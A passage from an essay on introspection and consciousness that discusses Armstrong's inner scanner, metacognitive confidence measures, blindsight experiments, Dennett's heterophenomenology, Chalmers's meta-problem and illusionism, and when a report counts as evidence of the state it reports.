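3. It connects the two. For example, when it detects its anger, it puts its head in cold water to stop itself from lashing out.

Lubinski and Thompson's pigeons had a signal for the effect of pentobarbital, but the experiment did not test whether they connected that effect with the way drugged birds behave. According to Armstrong, a person who says "I am angry" also goes beyond what introspection alone reveals. Introspection reveals individual mental events, and the word "I" adds the theory that they all belong to one mind.

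Armstrong's definition of a mental state works less well for beliefs. Godfrey-Smith points out that two people who believe Baltimore is in Maryland may behave differently, depending on what else they believe and what they want. Even with a million dollars at stake in a quiz, one might give a wrong answer because he thinks the money would corrupt him. Philosophers had already raised this objection against behaviourism. A brain process could still detect such a belief, but it would have to respond to something other than a typical effect on behaviour.

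### What the scanner is for

Armstrong thought that people need introspection to think towards a goal. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in their head may first get 60, then 42, and then add them. Armstrong argued that the person must be aware of which stage they have reached to know what to do next, just as a driver has to see the road to steer.

In *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, Stoljar objects that this confuses two requirements. The 60 and the 42 must influence the next step, but the man, whose attention is on the numbers rather than his mind, does not have to be aware that he is thinking of them. Armstrong had noticed that people sometimes solve problems in their sleep, and suggested that they are then aware of their thoughts without being aware of that awareness. Stoljar finds it more plausible that sleepers lack both kinds of awareness.

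If Stoljar is right, the man on the train could count the stops without monitoring his counting, because each number only has to prompt the next. This objection weakens Armstrong's explanation of why people have a scanner, but it does not show that they lack one. To show that, investigators need cases in which people perform a task equally well but differ in what they can report about their performance.

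### Confidence when right and when wrong

Psychologists look for such differences by asking people how confident they are in their answers. Suppose Ruth and Leo each see 100 pairs of circles and say which circle in each pair contains more dots. Both get 75 right and say they are confident in 60 of their answers.

| | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
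| Ruth | 50 of 75 (67%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Leo | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1.35 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth and Leo judge the dots equally well and are equally confident overall, but Ruth is better at monitoring her own judgments. A listener can use her confidence, but not Leo's, to tell whether an answer is likely to be right.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") describes how well someone tells two stimuli apart, whichever answer he or she tends to prefer. Suppose that Ruth and Leo say "right" on 75 per cent of the trials on which the right-hand circle has more dots, and on 25 per cent of those on which the left-hand one does. Then

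d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.25) ≈ 0.67 + 0.67 ≈ 1.35

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If they said "right" equally often in both cases, d′ would be zero.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define meta-d′ by imagining an ideal judge whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind each choice. Meta-d′ is the d′ this judge would need to produce a real person's confidence ratings. Ruth's meta-d′ is 1.17, which means her ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones as well as the ratings of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.17 would. Her own d′ is 1.35, so her ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1.17 / 1.35 ≈ 0.87. She loses roughly 13 per cent of the evidence when she judges how sure to be.

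The ratio is useful because meta-d′ alone depends on how easy the task is. Someone who guesses every answer cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, however good he is at monitoring. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* notes that the ratio can exceed 1 if people use information that reaches them after they have chosen.

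### Damage that affects confidence

In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested whether brain damage can impair monitoring on its own. They compared seven patients who had damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, with eleven patients who had damage to the temporal lobe and nineteen healthy people.

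Participants did two tasks of 200 trials each and rated their confidence after every answer. In one task, they saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. The computer adjusted the difference between the circles so that everyone got about 65 per cent right. In the other, they studied lists of 50 words, then saw a series of word pairs and picked the word they had studied from each pair.

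| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: correct answers | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Dots: average confidence (1 to 6) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Dots: meta-d′/d′ | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: meta-d′/d′ | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage needed about the same difference between the circles as the others and were about as confident on average, but their confidence predicted much less well whether they were right. When they judged words, their confidence predicted this as well as the others' did. The ratio therefore seems to depend on the condition of particular parts of the brain and on what the person is judging. This supports Armstrong's claim that detecting a state is a separate process from having it, but it also suggests that the brain has more than one scanner.

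Work on memory suggests a similar separation. According to *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Shimamura and Squire studied people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that can follow long-term alcohol abuse. These patients were worse than other people with amnesia at judging what they would recognise later, although both groups did equally well at recognition itself. Other researchers have calculated the ratio for monkeys, and *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* links their monitoring of memory to another part of the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys have no words for confidence, so this kind of monitoring does not require language, as Armstrong expected.

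### How good the measure is

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of this kind on large sets of existing data. To test whether they measured monitoring at all, he altered a small share of the confidence ratings, lowering them after right answers and raising them after wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should, but none was ideal. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell slightly when the task became easier and rose slightly when people gave higher ratings overall, although neither should affect it.

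People's ratios also vary from day to day, which is a larger problem. Rahnev used data from 70 people tested on six days. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agreement between days was 0.16 when he calculated each ratio from 50 trials, 0.29 with 200 trials (the number in each of Fleming and colleagues' tasks), and still only 0.42 with 400. A single person's ratio is therefore a poor guide to any lasting ability. Averages are steadier, but an average of seven patients is still uncertain, and the true effect of the damage may be smaller than the difference between 0.46 and 0.88.

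People also seem to know little about how well they monitor themselves. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports that people who rated themselves as better monitors on a questionnaire did somewhat worse on several measures based on their confidence.

Even with a perfect measure, we would not know how people arrive at their confidence. Fleming and colleagues mention that people may rely partly on how quickly they responded. Someone who thinks "I answered at once, so I must be right" is drawing the kind of inference that Bem described, and an observer with a stopwatch could draw it too. The measure also compares confidence with the outside world. Fleming and Lau note that a person who vividly hallucinates a target will be confident and wrong, though he may be describing his experience correctly.

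### Blindsight

Blindsight shows a wider gap between what people can do and what they report. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. Patients say they see nothing there, but some can point to a light in that area when an experimenter makes them guess. *Implicit Selective Attention* lists other abilities in such patients, including grasping objects, avoiding obstacles and telling facial expressions apart.

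These patients know the words for reporting a light and use them for lights in the rest of the visual field. Their hands respond differently to lights on the left and on the right. If overt discrimination were enough for a report, they would say that they saw the light. On Armstrong's account, the signal from the eye reaches the parts of the brain that guide the hand, but the monitoring that normally leads to "I see a light" fails or does not receive the input it needs.

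In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported something similar in monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) describes their experiment. The monkeys could locate lights in the affected part of the visual field when they had to choose a position. In another test, they could also press a large outlined square to signal that no light had appeared. When a light did appear in the affected part, they almost always behaved as if the trial were blank.

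Critics pointed out that the two tests differed in too many ways. The square was visible only in the second test, which took place months after the first, and the number of possible positions was also different. Nobody had checked whether healthy monkeys would show the same pattern with very faint lights.

Yoshida and Isa corrected these faults in an experiment with two monkeys whose left primary visual cortex had been surgically removed. In one task, a target always appeared in one of two places, and the monkey had to look at it. In the other, only 30 per cent of trials had a target, and the monkey had to keep looking straight ahead when no target appeared. Both tasks used the same targets in the same session. The researchers also tested the monkeys with faint targets on the unaffected side.

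A monkey that gets 90 per cent right when it must choose has presumably detected the target 80 per cent of the time and guessed correctly on half of the remaining trials. Yoshida and Isa used this reasoning to calculate how often each monkey should look at the target when it could also keep its gaze still.

| | Correct when a choice was compulsory | Expected when staying put was allowed | Actual |
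|---|---|---|---|
| Affected side, monkey T | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| Affected side, monkey A | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Faint target, normal side, monkey T | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Faint target, normal side, monkey A | 91% | 82% | 84% |

The monkeys treated many targets on the affected side as absent, even though they could have located them if forced to choose. They did not do this with faint targets on the normal side, so weak vision alone does not explain these responses.

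Staying put still falls short of saying "I see nothing". *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* points out that a monkey cannot explicitly deny seeing what it responds to, and these monkeys were working for juice. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* looked at a different sign, whether the monkeys stopped searching. They searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue appeared when they found it. A cue on the normal side made them stop. They could learn the location from a cue on the affected side, but they kept searching after it appeared, apparently unconvinced that the search was over.

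### Phillips's reply

Contrary to the usual description of blindsight, the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that patients have conscious but badly degraded vision in the affected area and are cautious about reporting it. If so, they deny seeing the light because their experience is too poor for them to call it seeing.

Caution can produce a large gap between what a patient reports seeing and how well he does when forced to choose. Suppose a patient distinguishes a light from a blank with a d′ of 1.35, but says "yes" only when the evidence is two standard deviations above its average on blank trials. He will then say "yes" to about 26 per cent of lights. If he must instead choose which of two places contains the light, he can pick the one with more evidence, however weak, and will be right about 83 per cent of the time. He would seem to have blindsight, although he used the same evidence in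 both tasks.

The well-studied patient G.Y. provides some support for Phillips. According to Yoshida and Isa, Paul Azzopardi found that G.Y. was reluctant to say that a stimulus was present until he was told to guess whenever he was unsure. The monkeys had the opposite tendency, so they did not miss targets out of caution. They were too ready to respond on the affected side, perhaps because looking at a target could earn them juice.

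Caution also cannot explain the whole gap. Yoshida and Isa varied how often a target appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to respond, and used the results to separate willingness from ability. The monkeys were still less able to tell a target from a blank than to locate one, and researchers have found a similar difference in G.Y. A defender of Phillips can answer that degraded vision need not resemble faint normal vision. It might let a patient compare two places but not recognise that anything is there.

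The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how to explain reports, because on either view an investigator who knows only that a patient points correctly cannot predict what he will say. If Phillips is right, patients can discriminate lights that they are unwilling to report, so their reports depend on a standard that their pointing does not have to meet. Ko and Lau have suggested that G.Y.'s reluctance to report comes from impaired monitoring. If Phillips is wrong, the signal guides the hand without producing anything that the patient would call seeing. Whether the state behind the pointing is an experience is a separate question.

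### Could a rational creature lack introspection?

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker objected to comparing introspection with perception. A rational person can be blind, so if introspection were like sight, a rational person could also be "self-blind". Such a person would have pains, beliefs and wishes, and understand what these are, but could learn about his own only in the way other people learn about them. Shoemaker argued that this is impossible.

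Stoljar illustrates the claim with a rational woman who is deeply in debt but does not know it, because she is on her way to her accountant and has not heard the bad news. It is much harder to imagine that she is in extreme pain without believing that she is. Shoemaker thought that a rational person in pain cannot fail to believe that she is, provided that she understands what pain is, it matters to her that she is in pain, and she has no evidence to the contrary.

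The claim is plausible for extreme pain but not for every mental state. Stoljar notes that English speakers know when they can shorten "want to" to "wanna". They accept "Who does Mary wanna go to the game with?", but the short form sounds wrong to them in some very similar sentences. They follow a rule that most of them cannot state and do not know they know, and they are not irrational for that.

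The patients with prefrontal damage do not refute Shoemaker, because they had lost only part of their ability to monitor one kind of judgment. People with blindsight do not refute him either. They would do so only if they really saw the light without believing that they did, and Phillips and his opponents disagree about whether this happens.

Even if Shoemaker is right that certain states and beliefs about them must go together in a rational creature, the brain may still need a scanner. His claim does not explain how pain brings about the belief that one is in pain, and a self-scanning process could be the mechanism. Stoljar observes that Shoemaker himself treated the existence of such a mechanism as a separate matter from the possibility of self-blindness. The objection therefore counts more against Armstrong's comparison of introspection with perception than against the mechanism he proposed.

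Armstrong's view of what introspection is for also brings him closer to Shoemaker than he seems to have realised. If people cannot think towards a goal without being aware of their thoughts, a creature that thinks rationally cannot be entirely self-blind. Stoljar concludes that, by Shoemaker's test, Armstrong does not hold a perceptual theory. Armstrong could avoid this conclusion by giving up the claim about mental arithmetic, which was doubtful anyway.

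### Does a monitor explain anything?

A sceptic may object that the monitor only renames the problem, since people's ability to tell what is going on in their own minds is explained by giving the same ability to something inside them. If the monitor has to understand anger to detect it, it is just a smaller person inside the first.

A scanner does not need to understand what it detects, however. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without any understanding of it, and a brain process could respond to anger in the same way. People could then learn to say a particular word in response to the process's output, as the pigeons learned to peck a particular key in each drug state. The proposal also does more than restate that people make reports, because it predicts that damage can impair monitoring while leaving the monitored ability intact. Fleming and colleagues' results support this prediction for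 judgments about dots. According to *Skill and self-knowledge*, Fleming and Daw developed a mathematical model in which the process that judges performance is distinct from the one that produces it, though the two are linked.

The complaint is stronger against an explanation of the details of what people say. A confidence rating indicates only how likely an answer is to be right, whereas the man on the train reports "seven" and the woman reports an orange after-image. Nobody has shown that a separate process detects the seven or the orange. In Kunz's recordings, silent counting produced patterns in the brain's speech areas, and these might lead directly to the spoken word without a scanner. It would be evidence for a scanner if a patient with otherwise normal speech could count silently to the right stop and get off the train, but could not say on the way what number he had reached.

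## Whether the explanation can stay neutral about what is reported

Armstrong thought that the state his scanner detects is a brain process. A philosopher who believes in immaterial minds could also accept the scanner, but hold that it detects only the effects of an immaterial ache on the brain. Falk wanted an explanation that both could use.

### Meaning, cause and existence

A man tells his family that a ghost moans in the attic. His daughter knows what he means, and she can look for the cause of his report without first deciding whether ghosts exist. She finds that he hears the moaning only when the wind blows across a cracked window, and it stops once she replaces the glass. Her father's report no longer gives her a reason to believe in a ghost, though she has not proved that the attic doesn't have one.

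Introspective reports raise questions about what the speaker means, what causes the report, and whether the reported thing exists. An explanation can be neutral about one of these and not another. Smart took a position on meaning by analysing after-image reports as claims about a likeness, which allowed him to leave open what kind of thing the speaker is reporting. Lubinski and Thompson left part of the cause open, because their pigeons might have responded to a drug's effects on the brain or on the gut.

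Falk wanted the explanation to stay neutral about whether the reported thing exists. It can do so only up to a point, because it must still specify some state that triggers the report. Suppose that state is a pattern of activity in the woman's visual cortex. The after-image may be that activity or something further that accompanies it. Or there may be no after-image, only activity that makes her believe in one.

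Whether after-images exist depends partly on what the person reporting one means by the word. If "after-image" means whatever state resembles the one that oranges usually cause, the activity that caused the report fits the description, and after-images exist. If it means an orange patch in a private space, nothing in the explanation fits. So once investigators know what caused the report, they can stay neutral about whether after-images exist only by staying neutral about what the word means or how the cause is related to the thing reported.

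### Dennett's heterophenomenology

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made neutrality about existence a rule for experiments. He called his method heterophenomenology, the study of how things seem to somebody else. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, describes a procedure with roughly four steps:

1. The investigator records what the subject says, along with any button presses that they have agreed to treat as answers.
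2. The investigator interprets these as sincere claims.
3. From the claims, the investigator compiles a list of what the subject believes about her experience. This list describes how things seem to her. The investigator treats it as a reader treats a novel, following the story without asking whether it is true.
4. The investigator looks for whatever in her brain and surroundings explains why she has these beliefs.

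When the woman reports her after-image, the list will include an orange patch that moves with her eyes. Investigators must explain why she believes in the patch, but they do not have to find anything orange. Dennett admitted that this neutrality can be "somewhat creepy". If a visitor ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would record that she believed this and ask her what the belief was like.

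The method gives subjects complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is going on inside them. Dennett thought most psychologists already worked this way. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they turned one of the objects round in their imagination. Shepard and Metzler tested these reports by measuring how long the answers took, and found that the time rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Other psychologists then proposed different explanations for the same times.

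Levine objected in 1994 that a theory must account for "conscious experiences themselves", and that Dennett had kept only what people say about them. Dennett replied by considering cases in which a person's experiences do not match her beliefs about them. If she has an experience that she does not believe she has, she cannot tell anyone about it, so it is as inaccessible to her as to the investigator. If she believes in an experience that she does not have, only her belief needs explaining. And if she says that part of her experience cannot be put into words, the investigator can record that claim as another belief to explain.

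This reply covers the cases in which belief and experience differ, but Levine was presumably more concerned with the ordinary case in which they agree. When a patient has an ache and believes that he has it, Dennett's rule does not settle whether explaining the belief also explains the ache. In *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), Levine argued instead that people are directly acquainted with the contents of their experience, but he conceded that it is unclear how this acquaintance can supply data for a theory.

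Another complaint is that the method misdescribes what subjects mean. A patient who says "my tooth aches" is talking about his tooth, not his beliefs. Dennett can answer that he uses "belief" in an undemanding sense. He compared beliefs to horsepower, which is a measure of an engine and not a part inside it. His list is neutral about whether the things subjects report exist, but not about what subjects mean, because an investigator still has to decide which belief to write down. The woman may believe that there is an orange thing in her mind, or only that she is in a state like the one she is in when she sees an orange. A sense-datum theorist would record the first belief and Smart the second, and asking her may not help if she has never thought about it.

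Other critics think the method is too neutral. Alvin Goldman argued that scientists rely on what subjects believe about their experience rather than suspending judgment. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, objects that Dennett denies the existence of felt qualities such as redness and itchiness. He prefers to accept reports as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged his critics to name one experiment that Velmans's method allows and his own forbids. Chalmers, who sided with Velmans, conceded that both methods allow the same experiments but said they differ over how to interpret the results.

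In an example from Dennett, experimenters flash the word "scared" on a screen and cover it so quickly that people say they saw no word. When asked to complete "fri_", these people tend to write "fright", while people who were shown "cold" tend to write "frigid". The subjects may have seen the word consciously and forgotten it at once, or they may never have been conscious of it. They cannot tell which, so Dennett leaves the question open until a theory that has succeeded elsewhere gives a reason to choose. This is sensible, but it keeps the explanation neutral only at the start of the investigation, because the theory that eventually decides the case will not be neutral.

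### Chalmers's meta-problem

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems about the mind from a hard one. The easy problems concern what people can do, such as learn, remember and report. Scientists can in principle solve these by finding the mechanisms that let people do these things. The hard problem is why there is anything it is like to be a creature with such mechanisms. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) takes up the further problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem.

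The reports Chalmers wants to explain are less common than "my tooth aches". They include "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", "your green might be my red", and the claim that there could be a zombie, a creature physically just like a human being but with no experience. Such reports are behaviour, so the meta-problem of explaining them is officially an easy problem.

Chalmers requires a topic-neutral solution, meaning one that does not mention consciousness or anything equivalent. This rules out saying that consciousness seems puzzling because it is puzzling and people notice this, since that explanation would itself need an explanation of consciousness. The reports need rewording too. Investigators can ask why people judge that they have "special properties that are hard to explain" without adding that these properties are conscious.

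A scanner of Armstrong's kind is probably part of the answer, but it cannot be all of it. Chalmers points out that people can also tell that they believe Canberra is in Australia, yet this belief does not strike them as mysterious. Thomas Nagel raised a related difficulty for Armstrong in 1970. If "pain" just means an inner state that tends to make people groan, it is hard to see why anyone ever worried whether other people feel pain.

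Some proposals try to supply the missing explanation. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* traces our puzzlement about consciousness to a particular way the brain processes sensory input, and predicts that creatures with such brains would be puzzled even in a purely physical world. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) attributes the puzzlement to an exaggerated expectation that other people, or we ourselves, could understand us perfectly. The two proposals need not conflict, since one concerns perception and the other social life.

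We also don't know how widespread the puzzlement is. Chalmers cites a 2018 study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, in which people judged that things connected with subjective experience would be relatively hard for science to explain. But in a survey of professional philosophers, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 27 per cent the view that it is not. A good solution must also explain why some people are not puzzled or get over their puzzlement.

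Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program that produces statements resembling some human reports about consciousness. Chalmers thinks most people would deny that the program is conscious, and he advises caution about using such statements to test machines for consciousness. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) nevertheless proposes a test based on verbal report for an ideal scenario, and compares it to finding out whether a person knows a hidden piece of information. The comparison helps only if a machine could not produce the right words without having the experience, and the program gives us reason to doubt that.

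White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the meta-problem can be solved neutrally. Each main position on the hard problem explains in its own way why people are puzzled, and White argues that nobody can choose between these explanations without already taking a side. The argument seems too pessimistic about explanations that posit different mechanisms, because experiments could show that one of the mechanisms does not exist. It is more convincing when two philosophers accept the same mechanism and disagree only about whether experience is part of it.

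### The debunking argument

A solution to the meta-problem might do to experience what the cracked window did to the ghost. Chalmers presents one argument about justification and another about coincidence. Together they run roughly as follows:

1. A full explanation of people's reports of experience does not need experiences.
2. If it does not, then it would be a coincidence if the reports agreed with the facts.
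3. Reports that could agree with the facts only by coincidence do not justify belief in what they report.
4. Therefore, reports of experience do not justify belief in experiences.

Philosophers have used similar arguments against belief in gods and in objective moral truths. The conclusion here is that introspective reports give no good reason to believe in experiences, which is weaker than saying that there are none.

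The argument is also stronger against some reports than others. "My tooth aches" and "no physical process could be this ache" may have different causes. A person might accept that the second is a mistake with an interesting explanation and still trust the first.

### When the experience is one of the causes

An identity theorist such as Place or Smart can reject the first premise. If the ache is a brain process, an explanation that refers to this process also refers to the ache, even if it never uses the word. An explanation may therefore depend on experience without mentioning it. Chalmers makes the same point about tables. Physicists could in principle explain why people believe in tables by mentioning only particles and forces. This would not be a reason to doubt that tables exist, because some of those particles make up the tables that cause the belief.

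The daughter's discovery was different because a cracked pane is not what her father meant by a ghost. The identity theorist must therefore show that a brain process could be what patients mean by an ache, and say which process it is. An explanation of "my tooth aches" might include activity in a nerve, further activity in the cortex, and the output of a monitor that detects this activity. Chalmers thinks identifying experience with the monitoring would be a confusion, since people take themselves to be reporting what the monitor detects.

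Even if experience helps cause our reports, its presence might seem lucky. Chalmers suggests that whenever the processes behind our reports could occur without experience, the truth of the reports looks like luck. *Consciousness & Coincidence* offers an apparent counterexample, an identity theory on which aches are carbon-based brain states and a silicon robot without aches could make all the same reports. A human patient's ache would still cause his report, and the mere possibility of the robot seems no more troubling than the possibility of someone who hallucinates a table.

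The identity theorist must also explain why the identity seems so unlikely. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* argues that Chalmers underestimates physicalism's ability to explain this. The physicalist it describes welcomes a debunking explanation, but only of the intuition that experience is not physical.

Philosophers who think that experience is more than a physical process can also reject the first premise. Chalmers favours the idea that experience carries out the processes that a topic-neutral explanation describes abstractly, much as neurons carry out a computation that can be described without mentioning them. He admits that it is hard to see how this would work, and that it may then seem lucky that experience is involved, because something else might have carried out the same processes.

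In *Introspection and Consciousness* (QOSHE, January 2026), Walter Veit argues that consciousness evolved to help animals deal with difficult trade-offs. This also bears on the first premise, because if he is right, an explanation of behaviour that really left consciousness out would be incomplete. But an illusionist can agree that something in animals has this function while denying that it has the felt quality people attribute to it.

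### Accepting the conclusion

Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, although it seems to. Keith Frankish, who named the view, accepts that people have pains in one sense. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that he accepts states that play the usual roles in thought and behaviour, but holds that introspection misrepresents them as having a special felt quality. The patient's tooth has sent signals, his brain has registered them as bad, and he wants them to stop. Frankish thinks that once science has explained these states and why the patient believes they have a felt quality, it has nothing left to explain.

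Many people find this incoherent because, they say, if it seems to the patient that he is in pain, that is already an experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* credits this objection to Chalmers, but Chalmers discusses it only to reject it. An illusion can be a false judgment. For example, people tend to judge, wrongly, that they see the whole scene in front of them in detail, and this error need not be a further detailed experience.

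*The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* (2024) answers that if the seeming is only a judgment, the illusionist's argument undermines only the justification for that judgment and does not show that experience is unreal. This is logically correct, since an unjustified belief can be true, but the same holds for belief in a ghost. If people's reports were the only reason to believe in felt qualities, and those reports no longer counted as evidence, it would be reasonable to stop believing in those qualities.

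Chalmers has a simpler argument against illusionism. People sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism is true, nobody does, so illusionism is false. An illusionist can answer that the theory predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees about the prediction but says that his evidence is the pain, not how obvious it seems to him. Neither side can then persuade the other, because they disagree about what counts as evidence.

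Illusionists need to explain why their view is so hard to believe. People readily accept that a stick in water only looks bent, but most find it absurd that pain only seems to hurt. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) argues that existing illusionist theories do not account for this difference, and he offers a new theory of introspection that might. His book *House of Mirrors* develops a framework he calls Meta-Cartesianism, which is meant to explain why this illusion is stronger than any perceptual one.

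Illusionists also have trouble defining phenomenal consciousness. If they define it as something no physical process could be, many physicalists will agree that it does not exist, which makes illusionism less distinctive. But if they define it only as what people have when they are in pain, denying it sounds absurd. Kammerer discusses this difficulty in a 2025 article, *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, cited in Closer to Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*. The difficulty is again about meaning, since Frankish and Place could agree about every event in the patient's brain and still disagree about whether he has what he reports, if they disagree about what he is claiming.

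### Awareness as justification

A realist about experience can grant the first two premises and reject the third. On this view, the patient's belief that he has an ache is justified by his awareness of the ache itself, not by a reliable chain of causes leading from the ache to the belief. Bertrand Russell called this awareness acquaintance and distinguished it from knowledge gained by inference. Chalmers has defended such a view, and adds that the ache may be part of the belief about it. If so, one can explain the patient's words without referring to the ache, but one cannot explain his belief that way, and the argument fails at an earlier premise.

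Illusionists ask how anyone knows that they are acquainted with an ache and do not merely think so. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2024) argues that realists have not established any infallible knowledge of experience that would rule out illusionism. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) distinguishes having an experience from being aware of it, sorts realist views into four kinds by how they treat the two, and concludes that realism is incoherent.

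A realist may not need introspection to be infallible. William Alston called a belief self-warranted if nobody can hold it without being justified, even though it may be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people treat many introspective beliefs this way. It would be absurd, for example, to ask someone what reason she has for thinking that her leg itches. But this convention does not show that her belief would still be justified if a complete explanation of it left the itch out.

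Another limit is that acquaintance can justify only the person who has it. The dentist is not acquainted with the patient's ache and has to rely on what the patient says. If the patient would have said the same thing without the ache, as the first premise implies, then his words give the dentist no reason to believe in it, however well justified the patient is. A realist who wants reports to inform listeners must hold that experience helps cause them, and will then probably reject the first premise as well.

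### Uses of mental talk other than describing

All these replies assume that introspective reports are meant to describe something. Thomasson, in *A Materialist Reconception of the Mind*, suggests that philosophers should first ask what different kinds of mental talk are for. If a statement has a purpose other than description, it does not have to match an inner object, so the question of whether it matches one by coincidence does not arise.

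Thomasson's main example comes from Sellars. A salesman who suspects that the shop lights are misleading him says that a tie looks green, not that it is green. Like the phrases that Martin noticed, this withdraws a claim, so a customer who finds the tie blue in daylight has less to blame him for. English grammar lets the salesman move from "the tie looks green" to "the tie has a green appearance". The noun may lead a philosopher to wonder where the appearance is and what it is made of. Thomasson thinks the salesman can talk about appearances and know about them without having observed any inner object.

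Talk about beliefs may have a different use. Thomasson draws on the philosopher Kristin Andrews, who found that people mention beliefs and desires most often when they explain their own behaviour or want to present someone else's in a good light. For example, a woman who has walked off with a stranger's umbrella might say "I thought it was mine", both to explain what happened and to ask the owner not to take her for a thief.

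This gives Thomasson an argument against replacing mental words with terms from neuroscience. Such terms might be better for predicting behaviour but useless for apologising. Her argument is weaker against proposals that concern only science. Irvine, for instance, wants scientists to drop the concept of consciousness, which would not stop anyone from apologising.

Before settling on his own account of after-images, Smart considered a non-descriptive one, in which the woman only expresses a temptation to say that there is an orange patch on the wall. He found this attractive because it would leave nothing non-physical to explain, but he thought she was also reporting something. He was probably right, since she would be making a mistake if she carelessly said "green". Thomasson does not claim that one account fits every mental word, and she leaves open how far the account of appearances extends.

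These accounts also do not remove the need for a cause. Something made the salesman start hedging, and something made the woman say "orange" rather than "green", whether or not she was describing that cause.

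## When a report is evidence of the state it reports

A dentist can treat the words "my tooth aches" as evidence of an ache without a theory of what aches are. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often patients say this when they have an ache than when they don't. Similarly, a pregnancy test is useful because it turns positive far more often for women who are pregnant than for women who are not.

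### The weight of a report

The evidential weight of a report is a ratio:

weight = P(report | state) / P(report | no state)

P(report | state) is the probability that a speaker makes the report when the state is present, and P(report | no state) is the probability that the speaker makes it when the state is absent. If the two are equal, the report is not evidence about the state. Otherwise, a listener can multiply the prior odds that the state is present by the ratio of the first probability to the second to get the updated odds.

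Lubinski and Thompson's pigeons, which pecked a key to report which drug they had received, provide real figures for this ratio. The first of the reporting birds chose "stimulant" in 9 of 10 cocaine sessions. It chose correctly in 18 of 20 saline sessions, so it chose "stimulant" in at most 2 of them. The ratio is therefore at least 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

Suppose a keeper did not see the injection but knows that cocaine and saline were equally likely. When the bird pecks "stimulant", the odds of cocaine rise from 1:1 to at least 9:1, a probability of at least 90 per cent. If only one injection in a hundred contained cocaine, a ninefold increase would raise the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8 per cent, so the bird would still probably have received saline.

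The ratio also depends on which alternatives the state is compared with. This bird made no mistakes in its 10 pentobarbital sessions, so it chose "stimulant" in at most 2 of the 30 sessions without cocaine, and the ratio against both alternatives together is at least 13.5. Similarly, "I'm in pain" might distinguish pain from comfort very well but from panic rather badly.

The bird's peck supports the claim that it was in a state that cocaine produces, but leaves open whether it felt anything. Suppose that a feeling could influence the peck only through the drug state. If the feeling always accompanied that state and never occurred without it, the peck would support the claim that the bird had the feeling by the same ratio of at least 9. If the feeling were as common without the drug state as with it, the ratio would be 1. The pecks would be the same in both cases, so counting them cannot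 show which case is the actual one.

### Four checks

A report can have a high ratio for reasons that make it less informative than it looks. Four checks help to find them:

1. *The report changes when someone changes the state independently.* Otherwise something else may cause both. Patients might complain of anxiety more often in hospital because they are more anxious there, or because nurses keep asking.
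2. *The link does not run through outward cues.* A diner who judges his hunger by his empty plate may usually be right, but he is reporting on the plate.
3. *The speaker does better than an observer who has the same outward information.* A listener who can already see the plate should ask how much the report adds to it. This means comparing cases in which the visible evidence is the same and only the state differs. If the ratio among those cases is 1, the report adds nothing.
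4. *The speaker's word was calibrated to that state.* If he learned it for something that merely tends to accompany the state, his reports will mislead whenever the two come apart.

A speaker can report her state without relying on outward cues and still tell us no more than an observer could. For example, a woman may feel her fear directly, yet tell her friend only what her pale face has already shown.

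*A hesitant defense of introspection* (Kriegel 2013) describes an experiment by Ramachandran and Hubbard that illustrates the comparison with an observer. Some people with synaesthesia say they see printed numerals in colours. The experiment used panels in which the numerals were hard to tell apart, and synaesthetes found the ones that differed from the rest faster than other people did. Both groups were shown the same panels, so the synaesthetes must have had some extra information, and their reports of colour had suggested what it was.

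### Pain ratings

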